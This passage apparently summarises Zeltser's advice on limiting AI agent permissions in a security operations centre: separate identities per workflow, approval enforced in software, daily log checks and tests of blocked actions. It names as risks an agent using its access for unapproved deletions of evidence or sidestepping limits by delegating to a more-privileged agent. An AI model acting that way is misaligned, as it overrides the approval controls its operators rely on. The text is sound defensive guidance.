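One agent can also serve several workflows that call for different levels of authority. Suppose an agent may purge phishing emails on its own but needs approval to purge anything during an internal investigation. If it uses one account for both, that account must be able to purge emails without approval, so a mistake in the investigation could destroy evidence. Zeltser recommends giving each workflow a separate identity, putting the approval rules in the software that runs the workflow, and not letting the agent choose which identity it uses. An agent also shouldn't be able to get around its limits by passing a task to another agent with more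 authority.

If the software can't separate the permissions, a manual check may help, such as comparing the agent's log with the matrix every day. This finds an unauthorized deletion a day late, which is tolerable only if the company can restore the email. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, Zeltser advises lowering the grant to one the company can enforce. In practice, the company may have to remove the agent's permission to delete and have a person do it.

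A product's settings can stop matching the matrix even if they were correct at first. An administrator might widen the agent's permissions during an emergency and forget to restore them, or the SOC manager might demote the agent in the matrix while the old settings stay in place. Zeltser recommends checking a sample of rows against the settings and timing how long each demotion takes to reach them. A company can test the settings by asking the agent to isolate a spare server without approval and seeing whether the software blocks it.
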